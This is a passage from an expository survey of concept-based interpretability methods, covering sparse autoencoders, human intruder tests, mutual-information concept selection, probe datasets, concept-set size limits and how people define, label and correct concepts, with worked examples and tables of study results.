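The revision becomes readable partly by looking for things that people would outline, and a network may also use patterns that don't fit that description. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, object to methods that assume a concept must be a small patch, part of an object or specific to one class. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

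z = f(Wx + b), and x ≈ Vz + b′.

W, V, b and b′ are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and f sets negative values to zero. Training forces most of the entries in z, called features, to be zero, so only a few are active at a time. The autoencoder is used because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as ducks and the colour yellow, and the features tend to separate them. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues leave out b and b′ and build the autoencoder into an image model, so that the model's answer depends only on the features. In one example, a feature for yellow contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus". All classes share the same features, so a feature for wheels can contribute to the scores for both buses and cars.

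Sparse autoencoders find too many features in a language model for people to name them all by hand. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses published autoencoders for Gemma 2, a small language model from Google. The version it uses has 26 layers, and the autoencoders find 16,384 features in each, or about 426,000 in total. A public platform called Neuronpedia records which passages of text activate each feature most strongly, and GPT-4o-mini then writes a short explanation of what those passages have in common. Most features get their names this way.

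Li and colleagues warn that such explanations are quick to produce but not robust. Their tool lets a researcher search for a concept, read the passages behind the matching features and try out new sentences. The researcher can also turn a feature up or down to see whether the model's output changes. This test is needed because a feature can be active whenever a concept appears without affecting what the model writes. Even a search for a familiar word can go wrong. "Interest" may mean a bank rate, a hobby or attention, so a developer has to specify which. The tool is for experts on language models, and its list of features is far too long to serve as a concept set for a lay user.

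### Testing whether people can read a concept

A concept that an algorithm has discovered first appears as a set of examples, so researchers test whether people can see what the examples have in common. In an intruder test, participants see several examples of one concept and one example of something else, and have to pick the odd one out. If the concept is "wheels", a door handle should be easy to spot. If participants can't see anything that the examples have in common, they have to guess.

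De Santis, Bich and colleagues (*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, 2025) used this intruder test on an image model that learns its own concepts during training. They also asked participants to choose a picture to complete a set and to name what a set showed. Sun, Wang and colleagues (*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, 2025) used intruder tests for concepts in text such as film reviews and news articles. Grobrügge and colleagues highlighted part of a picture and asked which of five groups of examples it belonged to.

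| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Santis and colleagues | 72 | Find the intruder, or complete a set of pictures | Accuracy up to 25% higher than with an earlier method for intruders, and up to 64% higher for completion |
| Sun and colleagues | 42 | Find the intruder among four pieces of text | 70% to 90% correct, depending on the subject; 35% to 85% with three other methods; guessing gives 25% |
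| Grobrügge and colleagues | 41 | Match a highlighted region to one of five concepts | 70% correct with the revised method, 43% with ACE and 31% with the original multi-dimensional method; the researchers put guessing at 20% |

In all three studies, the researchers' own method performed best. Grobrügge and colleagues' figures are probably a little high for every method, because they excluded participants who scored below 20%. But the differences between methods are large, and the comparison uses the same participants for each method.

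People can pass these tests without having a word for the concept. In the study by De Santis and colleagues, participants saw concepts that the researchers describe as "long, slender objects" or close-up pictures of small animals. A reader could learn to recognise either one, but for most people neither has a ready name like "bird". Asking participants to name the concept is therefore a stricter test, provided that researchers then compare the answers.

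Grobrügge and colleagues asked participants which concepts they recognised and had them describe each of those in one or two words. Participants recognised 67% of the concepts from the revised method, 50% from the original method and 46% from ACE. The researchers then measured how similar the descriptions were in meaning by converting them into lists of numbers, which are closer together for words with related meanings. With the revised method, different people's descriptions of the same concept had an average similarity of 0.49, compared with 0.28 for descriptions of different concepts. With the original method, the averages were 0.41 and 0.38, so the descriptions hardly distinguished one concept from another.

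People recognised half of the original method's concepts but could match a region to the right one only 31% of the time, because many of the concepts for a class looked alike. If everyone would call five groups of examples "fur", each group is easy to recognise, but an explanation made from them would tell the reader very little. When Grobrügge and colleagues counted only recognisable concepts that a participant had described differently from the others in the same question, the original method's share fell from 50% to 38%, and the revised method's from 67% to 61%.

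Studies with people are too slow to run after every round of training, so Sun and colleagues use language models as stand-ins for the reader. Their system learns 20 concepts from a collection of texts, and each concept highlights certain words. GPT-4o receives the ten strongest examples of a concept and either summarises it in at most ten words or replies that it finds no relation. GPT-4o-mini then receives only the summary and marks the words in other texts that fit it. If its marks match the words that the concept highlights, the summary has captured the concept. Any difference counts as an error, which further training reduces. When GPT-4o finds no relation, training weakens the concept.

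Sun and colleagues checked the stand-ins by asking people to rate their agreement with them from 1 to 5. For the summaries, 42 participants gave average ratings between 4.1 and 4.6, depending on the subject. For the marked words, 21 participants gave ratings between 4.2 and 4.6. These ratings are encouraging, but people may accept a plausible description that they would never have written themselves. The intruder test is better evidence because participants had to find the answer on their own. The method used about 22% more computing resources than the best rival, all during training.

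Other substitutes for human readers measure different things. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use a separate image network to compare the image regions that activate a concept, then subtract the similarity that a random concept would get. The result shows whether the examples resemble one another but doesn't name the concept. *ConSim* (2025) gives concept explanations to language models instead of user-study participants. It treats the results as an approximation that can justify a study with people but not replace one.

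A language model can probably summarise "telangiectasia" as easily as "red spots", so a concept could pass its test and still mean nothing to a patient. Sun and colleagues worked mostly with reviews and news, where the model's vocabulary is close to the public's. In medicine, a developer who relied on the same test could end up with a list of concepts that suits dermatologists rather than patients.

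## Choosing a small concept set for a task

A list of candidate concepts is usually too long to show readers. Even the 112 bird attributes that researchers commonly use from CUB would take a reader several minutes to check. The developer therefore has to choose a set C of only k concepts from the candidates Z. The set should predict the answer, the model should be able to detect every concept in it, and readers should be able to recognise each concept and get through the whole list. Intruder tests and similar checks deal with recognition. Meeting the other requirements is harder than it looks, partly because the value of a concept depends on which others are already in the set.

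### Why the best concepts may not make the best set

The usual measure of how well concepts predict an answer is mutual information. It is the amount of uncertainty about the answer that disappears once someone knows the concepts. Uncertainty here means entropy, written H and measured in bits. The toss of a fair coin has one bit of entropy, and two tosses have two. If Y is the answer, then

I(Y; C) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

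where H(Y) is the uncertainty beforehand and H(Y | C) is the average uncertainty that remains. The developer wants the set with the largest I(Y; C) among all sets with |C| = k.

Suppose a photograph shows one of four equally likely species, and there are three candidate concepts:

| Species | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | No | No | Yes |
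| D | No | No | No |

With four equally likely species, the entropy H(Y) is 2 bits. Any one concept narrows the four species down to two, so each carries 1 bit alone and all three tie when ranked individually. But concepts 1 and 2 always agree, so knowing both still doesn't distinguish A from B, and the pair carries only 1 bit. Concepts 1 and 3 together identify the species and carry the full 2 bits.

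Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Concept Models*, give belly colour and wing colour as a realistic example of overlapping concepts. Each may help identify a bird, but they tend to go together, so a set may need only one.

Trying every possible set soon becomes impractical because the number of sets grows very quickly as the list gets longer. There are 376,740 ways to choose 6 concepts from 28. Barker and colleagues compare two shortcuts. Forward selection starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the concept that raises I(Y; C) the most. In the example, it might start with concept 1 and would then add concept 3, because concept 2 contributes nothing new. Backward elimination starts with all candidates and repeatedly drops the concept whose removal lowers I(Y; C) the least. It would drop concept 1 or concept 2 first, since either can replace the other.

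Both shortcuts are greedy, meaning they take the best next step and never go back, so neither is certain to find the best set. Forward selection can miss concepts that are informative only together. If the answer depends on whether two concepts agree, for example, each may carry no information alone, which leaves forward selection no basis for picking either. Backward elimination starts with both in the set, so it can detect that removing one loses information.

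### Six bird concepts instead of 28

To compare concept sets, Barker and colleagues needed a label predictor that works with any of them. An ordinary predictor requires a score for every concept. Setting the unused scores to zero doesn't work well on its own, because a zero could also mean that the concept is absent. Their predictor therefore also receives a mask, which has a 1 for each concept in use and a 0 for each unused one. If a model has three concepts and leaves out the second, the input is (c₁, 0, c₃, 1, 0, 1). During training, the masks vary at random in size and content, so one network learns to predict the label from any subset.

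This also lets a user change the concept set later without retraining the model. For example, a user could remove the concept of sex or attractiveness from a model that works with photographs of faces. Barker and colleagues warn that some of the bias can remain, because other concepts may be closely correlated with the one removed.

The method chooses concepts separately for each photograph. It can't use the true answer, so it looks for the concepts that leave the label predictor least uncertain. For a well-trained predictor, this is equivalent to maximising mutual information. The bird test used 28 concepts such as "wing colour", and the table shows how often the model named the right species. The last column shows the results for concepts that people picked in an experiment described below.

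| Concepts used | Backward elimination | Forward selection | Random choice | People's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4% | 16.1% | 4.4% | 0% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 46.4% | 26.9% | 18.9% |
| 6 | 75.5% | 62.6% | 55.5% | 42.7% |
| 12 | 75.8% | 65.7% | 71.3% | 53.0% |
| All 28 | 75.3% | 75.3% | 75.3% | – |

Six concepts chosen by backward elimination worked as well as all 28. Forward selection did worse than random selection at 12 concepts. This may be because the method rewards confident predictions, and a network's predictions from only one or two concepts can be confident but wrong.

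The explanations are less simple than "six concepts" suggests. Each of the 28 concepts is a group of CUB's yes/no attributes, so "wing colour" has several possible values. The six also change from one photograph to the next, so the model needs detectors for all 28, and a regular user would eventually have to learn them all. The label predictor is a neural network with two hidden layers rather than a weighted sum, so the reader can see which six concepts went in but not how they produced the answer.

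### What people chose for themselves

Barker and colleagues also showed 30 people in the United States 30 bird photographs each and asked them to tick every concept that seemed relevant for predicting the species, with no limit on the number. The 900 selections form a public dataset called CUB-Sel.

People given the same photograph disagreed a great deal, and their selections differed by 9.6 concepts on average. For one bird, a participant ticked size, shape, bill length, bill shape, wing shape and wing pattern, but no colours. Another ticked nine concepts for the same bird, six of them colours. The number of concepts ticked varied widely between people and between photographs, which is a reason to let users adjust the list.

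The selections were also poor inputs for the model. With six concepts chosen by people, it identified the right species 42.7% of the time, compared with 55.5% for six chosen at random. Participants often ticked "shape" and "bill length", which backward elimination rarely selected. They seldom ticked "nape colour" or "under-tail colour", and some said they had trouble understanding such terms. Barker and colleagues conclude that people prefer generic concepts that are easy to understand, even when specific ones carry more information.

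This result is a problem for a developer who hopes to get a good concept set by asking lay users what matters, because their list may suit them and still make the model much less accurate. It doesn't show that people are bad at choosing concepts for themselves, since the experiment measured only which concepts help the network identify birds. A person might do better with bill length than with under-tail colour. The participants also weren't necessarily birders.

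### The same model with different example pictures

A concept that looks informative in a table is of little use if the model can't detect it. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, a 2023 computer vision conference paper by Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, examines this problem, where the labelled examples come from, and how many concepts people can deal with.

Methods such as TCAV need a probe dataset, a set of inputs labelled with concepts, to link a trained model's behaviour to those concepts. Developers often use whichever dataset has labels. The researchers explained one network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, with two common probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. The network and the methods stayed the same, but the explanations changed:

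- In the first method, a weighted sum of concepts imitates the network's answers. For "hockey arena", the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.
- The second method gives names to individual neurons. Around half of the 123 neurons received very different names from the two datasets. (The paper gives 60 in one place and 69 in another.) One neuron was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.
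- For TCAV, they compared the two activation vectors for each of 32 concepts. The average cosine similarity was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, although the vectors detected their concepts reasonably well.

Some of this is due to the pictures. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k, and "dog" became one of the top concepts for cornfields when Pascal was used. Pascal's photographs of bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible.

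Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. They suggest checking the match by retraining only the network's last layer to reproduce the original answers on the probe pictures. In their tests, the retrained layer could use all of the network's visual features, not just named concepts, yet it matched the original answers for only 75.7% of the ADE20k pictures and 63.7% of the Pascal pictures. They treat these figures as upper limits on how much of the model an explanation based on each dataset can account for.

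The same applies to mutual information, which a developer has to estimate from a collection of examples. A concept set chosen using one collection may no longer be the best when the photographs change.

### Concepts that are harder to detect than the answer

An explanation such as "bathroom, because there is a toilet" suggests that the network recognises the toilet first and infers the room from it. That is doubtful if toilets are harder for the network to recognise than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by measuring learnability, or how accurately a model can be trained to detect a concept. They trained a linear classifier for each concept on the output of a standard image network.

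The classifiers were scored with average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the pictures that contain a concept above those that don't. It also depends on how common the concept is, so every score was adjusted as if concepts and classes were equally rare. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they explain. For the bird photographs, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species.

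The explanations might still have used only the easy concepts, so the researchers checked the five most important concepts for each of ten random scenes. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder, from "toilet" at 39.9% down to "screen door" at 9.6%.

The adjustment behind these low percentages makes the comparison between concepts and classes fair, but it also makes every detector look worse than it would to a user. For example, a detector might find 80% of striped chests and wrongly report stripes on 5% of plain ones. If one bird in five has a striped chest, 80% of the detector's reports of stripes are right. If the calculation assumes that only one bird in 200 has one, the figure falls to 7%. Barker and colleagues report 96.6% for bird attributes, but they used a different detector and measured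 plain accuracy.

The comparison is still a reason to be cautious about explanations of a finished network. It suggests using only concepts that are easier to learn than the answer, but this is hard to do because the typical concept in these datasets isn't easier to learn. Ramaswamy and colleagues also note that even when a concept is easier to learn, the network may not use it. A network may be able to detect a toilet and still recognise bathrooms by their tiles.

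### Where the limit of 32 concepts comes from

For the third part of their study, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon's crowd-work site. Participants saw a photograph and a list of concepts, and marked each concept as present or absent. The interface used these marks to calculate scores for four kinds of scene, and participants then said which scene the model had predicted. The study included only photographs for which correct marks would give the model's prediction the highest score.

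Separate groups had lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A fourth group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Concepts present that people found (recall) | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Accuracy at predicting the model's answer | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
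| Share preferring this length | 28% | 33% | 21% | – |

The preferences come from a separate question, in which participants saw how often explanations of different lengths matched the model's answers. Only 6% wanted 64 concepts, and the remaining 12% must have chosen four, the only other option.

The paper derives an upper bound of 32 concepts from these results, and later work often treats that limit as a rule. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* cites the study for a "strict upper bound of 32" and for eight as the length with the highest accuracy. Bogani and colleagues cite it as a reason for giving their sparrow model only six concepts.

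The study supports shorter lists, but it doesn't show that anything changes at 32 concepts, which was the longest list anyone marked. Most of the fall in recall came between 8 and 16 concepts. People also spent less time on each concept as the list grew, about 2.2 seconds with 8 and 1.4 seconds with 32, so they may have missed more because they were hurrying. People given 32 concepts saw five photographs instead of ten, because the full set had proved too long and overwhelming.

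Accuracy hardly changed. The gap between 64.8% and 63.6% is far too small to show that eight is the best length, because the standard deviations are above 20 percentage points. Participants missed more concepts on long lists, but each missed concept probably mattered less. The interface also added up the weights for them. Someone looking at 32 weights on a page would have to add them up or guess, and might do considerably worse. Overall, long lists took more time and attention without helping people to predict the model. Even with short lists, people did little better than with ten example pictures, which took less time.

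The limit applies to each explanation, not to the whole concept set. A model for 200 species may need hundreds of concepts but show only a few for any one photograph. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), accuracy keeps rising until the set has about 300 concepts, although 50 already give reasonable results. Some tasks need far fewer. When Sun and colleagues varied their text model's set from 10 to 50 concepts, accuracy barely changed, but beyond 20 the concepts became less meaningful and harder to tell apart. *Clarity* (2026) proposes a score that falls when an explanation shows too many concepts or ones that don't fit the picture. These results are a reason to test several set sizes on the task at hand.

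### One ordered list for every size

Choosing k in advance is awkward if some readers want 8 concepts and others 32. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a single model that works with concept sets of several sizes. The model puts its concepts in a fixed order, and each larger set contains all the smaller ones.

The order comes from a greedy rule that needs only pairwise comparisons. At each step the next concept is the one with the highest value of

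I(c; Y) − average of I(c; s) over the concepts s already chosen.

The first term rewards information about the answer, and the second penalises overlap. In the four-species example, once concept 1 is in the set, concept 2 scores 1 − 1 = 0 and concept 3 scores 1 − 0 = 1, so concept 3 is added next. Separate label predictors then learn to predict the answer from the first 8 concepts, the first 16 and so on. They all train together with the concept detectors, so the early concepts have to be useful at every set size. Each predictor is a weighted sum, which makes it easier to follow than the network Barker and colleagues used.

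On the birds, the model was right 40.9% of the time with 8 attributes, 63.2% with 16, 71.8% with 32 and 73.2% with all 112. Eight attributes do much worse here than six concepts did for Barker and colleagues because these are single yes/no attributes rather than groups, and every photograph gets the same ones. A second collection of pictures, with 256 attributes, needed far more of them. Accuracy was only 35.4% with 32 attributes and reached 94.6% with 128. Limiting the model to 32 attributes would therefore barely reduce its accuracy on the birds but would make it far less accurate on the second collection.

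Chen and colleagues also claim that the ordering makes a model much cheaper to check. If a person has to verify all K concepts, doubling the list doubles the work. With their order, the abstract states, the work grows only with the logarithm of K, so doubling the list adds a fixed amount. The argument assumes that the person checks the first level of concepts, corrects any mistakes, and goes on to the next level only if the answer is still wrong. The expected number of concepts to check is then

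E = Σ kᵢ × P(i), for all levels i,

where kᵢ is the length of the list at level i, and P(i) is the probability that the person can stop there. Suppose that each list is r times as long as the one before, and that the probability shrinks by a factor γ at each level. Everything then depends on the product rγ. If it is below 1, the cost levels off however long the full list is. If it is exactly 1, the cost grows with the logarithm of K. If it is above 1, the cost grows as K to the power 1 + log_r γ.

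The logarithm therefore holds only in the middle case, which the bird results don't clearly fit. If the lists double in length, γ would have to be 0.5 for the logarithm to hold. Chen and colleagues fitted a value of 0.9636, and their curve accounts for less than half of the variation in the data. If each level in that fit is a doubling, the exponent is 0.95, which is almost as bad as checking every concept. If each level is a single concept, the fit implies that a person would check about 26 concepts on average before the answer was correct, which is far fewer than 112 but still a lot for one photograph.

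The rule for stopping is a bigger difficulty. In the experiments, a program supplied the true concept values. A real user can stop "once the answer is right" only if they already know the right answer, in which case they don't need to check the model's. The most striking result was near-perfect accuracy after three corrections on photographs of celebrities. But the model's task was to predict the label "attractive", which is also the first concept in the published ranking. If the experiment used that ranking, the first correction gave the model the answer.

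*AnyBottle* (2026) also orders its concepts, but uses fewer of them for inputs where the model is already confident. It builds the list by finding the inputs where the concept model imitates an existing network worst, then adding concepts for what the network uses there. Readers could get a shorter list for easy photographs, but the lists would be longest for difficult ones, where they most need to check.

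### Concepts that change what to do

Some models choose actions instead of labels. In reinforcement learning, a model called an agent acts repeatedly and learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) argues that a concept is worth including only if it separates situations in which the agent's choice has different consequences.

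They illustrate this with four positions in a loop, numbered 1 to 4. The agent can move left, move right or stay, and it earns a reward of 1 for each step that starts in position 1 or 3. It can use only one concept. With "the number is even", it can stay on odd numbers and move on even ones, as it should. With "the number is divisible by 3", it can identify position 3 but can't tell the other three apart, so it leaves position 1 when it should stay. The agent earns 9.5 in total with the first concept and 9.1 with the second, though both are equally easy for a person to understand.

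The general definition uses Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and acting according to the agent's policy afterwards. Rewards count for less the later they come. The distance between two situations is the largest difference that any action makes:

D(s, s′) = max over a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|.

A concept set is good if situations with the same concept description are close together by this measure. If ε is the largest distance between any two such situations, the agent loses at most 2ε / (1 − d)² compared with the best possible agent, where d is the weight given to a reward one step later. This bound is loose, allowing a loss of 200ε when d = 0.9.

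Raman and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every long list. They solve a simplified version on a sample of situations, which took under ten minutes in each of their tests. The tests covered three video games, balancing a pole on a cart, and insulin dosing for a simulated patient with diabetes. The agent could use a quarter of the candidate concepts. With perfect concept detectors, the method beat three simpler ones in four of the five tests, by 44% over the best alternative for insulin and by 5% in a boxing game. It did poorly in Pong. In a maze with a locked door, it kept concepts for the direction the agent was facing, which two of the simpler methods left out.

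Learnability matters here too, because a well-chosen set doesn't make up for poor detectors. On a scale from 0 to 100, the pole-balancing agent scored 77 with three concepts and detectors that were 95% accurate. It scored at most 38 with only two concepts, and at most 43 with detectors that were 85% accurate.

The method also works for ordinary labels, where it looks for concepts that separate as many pairs of examples with different labels as possible. In the four-species example, concepts 1 and 2 together separate four of the six pairs of species, and concepts 1 and 3 separate all six. From CUB's 312 attributes, it chose 80 that gave accuracy within 0.6 percentage points of the usual 112, which Raman and colleagues describe as the manual selection. This result is modest because researchers got the 112 by keeping attributes that are common in at least ten species, and a simple method that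 looks for attributes with a good mix of yes and no did just as well. Eighty attributes are also far too many for a person to check.

No people took part in these tests, and a program made the corrections. The method does not account for whether a reader would understand a concept such as "ball velocity below −1".

### When the criteria conflict

Some methods balance two of the criteria. *ReCBM* (2026) adds one concept at a time, comparing each possible set with the full list on how well it preserves the accuracy of the answers and the detection of concepts. It picks the concept that makes the worse of the two results as good as possible, so a gain in one can't make up for a loss in the other. For microscope pictures of blood cells, it needed 3 concepts to recognise a neutrophil, 6 for a basophil and 11 for a lymphocyte. The neutrophil set is small, but one of its concepts is an "unsegmented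 band nucleus", and a patient would not know what to look for.

Suppose a model has to distinguish four equally likely songbird species, all with the usual perching shape. The concept "perching shape" gives 0 bits of information about the species because it is true of all four, even though it is easy to judge and readers would probably like it, since participants in CUB-Sel often picked "shape". If two of the species have a grey nape and two a brown one, "grey nape" gives 1 bit, the most a yes/no concept can, but many readers won't know that the nape is the back of the neck.

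Readers also get less information from a concept they often misjudge. If they judge the nape correctly 70% of the time, and are equally likely to err in either direction, they get only 0.12 bits of information about the species from it. The same calculation applies to a detector that is right 70% of the time. A developer who looked only at the table of species would keep the nape because it provides 1 bit there. One who asked readers which concept they found easy would choose the shape, which provides no information about the species.

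Better wording can sometimes remove the conflict. If the concept were reworded as "grey on the back of the neck" and readers then judged it correctly 95% of the time, it would give them 0.71 bits of information. But they still couldn't check it in a photograph taken from the front.

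## How people define, label and correct concepts

Changing "grey nape" to "grey on the back of the neck" may help readers, but it doesn't change what the detector has learned. A detector learns from examples, and somebody has to decide which birds count as grey. People make similar decisions when they correct a model already in use. Some of these decisions require only good eyesight, while others require years of training in the subject.

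### Defining a concept item by item

In medical records, even an everyday concept like "anxiety" is expensive to label, because someone has to read a patient's whole file to decide whether it applies. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, ask the user about the codes in the files instead, such as diagnoses and prescriptions. A concept is a list of codes, and it counts as present if a file contains at least one of them. A logistic regression then predicts the outcome from the concepts. The user builds the lists as follows:

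1. The user starts each concept with one item, such as "generalized anxiety" for anxiety.
2. The program tries adding each remaining item to the list and measures how accurate the model's predictions would be. It shortlists the best items, up to 5% of all those in the data.
3. From the shortlist, it proposes the item that the user seems most likely to accept. This is usually one that occurs in the same files as items the user has already accepted.
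4. The user accepts or rejects the proposal. If the user accepts it, the item joins the list and the program retrains the label predictor.
5. After a fixed number of proposals, the program moves on to the next concept.

The program needs both step 2 and step 3. If it used only accuracy, it might keep proposing insomnia codes for "anxiety", since both conditions can predict the same outcome. If it used only resemblance, it could fill a diabetes concept with codes for one type of the disease and never add codes for the other. The user can reject "other insomnia" even if including it would improve the predictions.

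Lage and Doshi-Velez tested the method on restaurant reviews, where the items were words and the model predicted good or bad ratings. They also used hospital records, where the model predicted whether patients with depression would receive a certain type of antipsychotic within a year. The table compares the method with two other ways of using feedback, each with a fixed number of interactions. "Concepts" is how often the model's concepts matched the intended ones.

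| Method | Restaurants: concepts | Restaurants: ratings | Patients: concepts | Patients: prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject items | 70.7% | 78.0% | 77.8% | 60.6% |
| Label whole examples | 61.2% | 75.3% | 59.8% | 58.1% |
| Choose words or codes that anchor a topic | 59.6% | 81.1% | 64.8% | 61.1% |
| Random forest (no concepts) | – | 93.5% | – | 67.0% |

The new method matched the intended concepts best, but it predicted the outcomes much worse than a random forest, a standard method that uses all the items directly. The 60.6% accuracy on the patients is weak, since guessing would be right half the time.

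The user in these tests was a program that accepted any item on a list the researchers had written in advance, so it never got tired or made a mistake. Lage and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that a real user might accept an item that seems to belong but makes the concept worse. This could easily happen with the restaurant lists, where one concept ended up with "comfortable", "welcoming", "vibe", "casual" and "ambiance". A lay person would accept all of these words, but under the method's rule, the concept counts as present even if a single review calls a restaurant "not comfortable".

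In the hospital task, a patient knows what anxiety is but may not know that alprazolam treats it, so a clinician has to define even this everyday concept.

### Describing a concept to an image generator

People usually define a visual concept with example images, but there may be no ready collection of photographs for a concept like "fuzzy orange" on a bee. In *CoProNN*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) generate the examples from an expert's text description of the concept, using the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. They tried this on five species of wild bee that people often confuse. An entomologist working with them reduced the differences to three concepts: "fuzzy orange", "fuzzy yellow with black stripes" and "smooth shiny dark brown".

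The program runs the generated pictures and a set of random pictures through the existing network and stores the activations. To explain a new photograph, it runs the photograph through the same network and finds the ten stored pictures with the closest activations. If six of the ten are "fuzzy orange" pictures, that concept scores 0.6. In the bee study, the explanation listed a concept as present if it scored at least 0.4. Because the stored pictures include random ones, all three concepts can score low.

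Because the concepts compete for the same ten places, the method has trouble with a bee that shows two of them. *Andrena bicolor* has an orange thorax and a shiny brown abdomen, but the method gave only one of the two a high score. Its scores matched the entomologist's description better than those of TCAV and another older method for four of the five species. It did worse than both on the plain orange *Andrena fulva*.

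The prompt had to describe the bee's appearance in plain words because the image generator produced a common honey bee when asked for "Andrena fulva". The resulting pictures are often distorted. For a test with zebras, Chiaburu and colleagues could have got much better pictures by asking for a zebra, but those would have shown the answer instead of the concept "white animal with black stripes".

A lay person could write a prompt like "fuzzy dark orange bee" and check whether the pictures fit it, but it takes an entomologist to know that these three concepts are enough to separate the species. The method works best with concepts joined by "and", so even an expert's description can be hard to use if it needs an "or", for instance because the males and females of a species look different.

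Chiaburu and colleagues also asked people to identify ten bees with the model's help. The 34 who saw explanations got 8.24 right on average, compared with 8.05 for the 41 who saw only the model's answers. The researchers call this a trend, but the difference could be chance, since the two groups' scores had standard deviations of 1.28 and 1.64.

### Naming what a heatmap marks

Crowd workers can also name concepts after a network has been trained. In *What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021), workers see photographs with heatmaps of the areas that influenced the network's output. They draw a box around each thing in those areas and name it, along with attributes such as its colour. For an ambulance, a worker might enter "cross" and "blue". A program corrects the spelling and groups similar words, then builds a table with a row for each photograph and a column for each concept.

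The rest is ordinary statistics. A chi-square test checks whether a concept is unrelated to the network's answer, and a quantity called Cramér's V measures how strong the relation is. For a yes/no concept and two possible answers,

V = √(χ² / n),

where n is the number of photographs and χ² measures how far the counts are from what one would expect with no relation. Suppose workers mark a stripe in 60 of 100 photographs that the network calls ambulances and in 10 of 100 that it calls vans (invented numbers). With no relation, each group would have 35. Here χ² is about 55 and V is 0.52, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program can also test combinations, such as "stripe and no flashing light".

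Balayn and colleagues tested whether the method finds real faults by training networks on deliberately biased pictures. In one set, photographs of men carried a date and time while those of women carried only a date, and concepts such as "hour" and "minute" ranked highest, with a V of 0.93. Another network had learned to distinguish lobsters, great white sharks and tench, a freshwater fish. The method linked sharks to water, lobsters to plates, and tench to grass, trees and human faces, as anglers often hold the fish up for the camera.

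In those tests, the researchers named the regions themselves. When crowd workers named the regions in the fish photographs, the main biases still appeared, but only 48% of the workers' concepts matched the researchers', and they covered only 61% of the researchers' list. Much of the difference was in vocabulary. Workers wrote "oyster" and "shrimp" where the researchers had "shellfish", and the program grouped a lobster's antenna with words about network equipment.

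Workers also sometimes used more precise words than the researchers, such as "caudal fin" for a shark's tail fin. The instructions had encouraged them to look things up, so lay readers might not understand the resulting list. Words can also be too general. When the researchers labelled every part of a lobster "lobster", they learned only that the network used the concept "lobster" to recognise lobsters. They needed words like "claw" and "plate" to find out whether it relied on the animal or its surroundings.

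A lay worker can name a plate or a face, but can't tell from the table whether the network used it. In one test with written dates, "coat" was weakly related to the answer because coats often appeared next to the text. Any mistakes in the heatmaps also carry over into the results, since workers only name what the heatmaps highlight.

### When people aren't sure of a label

A yes/no label doesn't record how sure the labeller was. Skirzyński and colleagues looked at the ten datasets that papers on concept bottleneck models use most often. They marked eight as having subjective concepts and six as having incorrect or uncertain labels. Five have missing labels, for example because part of a bird wasn't visible.

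If a sparrow has its back to the camera, the photograph doesn't show whether its chest is striped. Koh and colleagues dealt with inconsistent bird labels by giving every photograph of a species the same labels. If the species has striped chests, a model trained this way treats the chest as striped even when it is hidden. A user who answers "I don't see any stripes" is describing the photograph, but the model learned from labels that describe the species.

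A system could let people enter how sure they are. In the sparrow model, a user who is 70% sure of the stripes could set the score to 0.7 instead of 1. The sum becomes −1 + 2 × 0.7 = 0.4, and the probability of Savannah is 0.60, compared with 0.73 for a definite "yes". The label predictor learned only from ones and zeros, but it gives a sensible result for 0.7 because it is a weighted sum. A more complicated predictor might react to 0.7 in ways nobody intended. People also vary in what they mean by "70% sure".

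### Correcting one score

In the original sparrow example, the detector missed the stripes and the model predicted "Le Conte's". The user corrects this by setting "striped chest" to present, which only requires seeing the stripes. The score moves from −1 to 1, the probability of Savannah rises from 0.27 to 0.73, and the model changes its answer to "Savannah". The correction doesn't retrain the detector, so the detector could miss the stripes in the next photograph too.

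Skirzyński and colleagues call this confirmation and distinguish it from manipulation, in which the user edits the input. For example, someone could digitally enhance faint dots in a photograph of skin until the detector finds them. Unlike confirmation, which bypasses the detector, manipulation shows what the detector responds to. But it takes more skill, and an edit meant to change one concept may change the scores of others. The results below are all for confirmation.

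With six concepts, a user can check everything. With 112, the model needs a policy for choosing what to ask. The policy in *Measuring What Matters* looks for corrections that would change the answer. For a set S of concepts, it calculates

resp(S) = Σ P(a), for all values a of those concepts that would change the model's answer.

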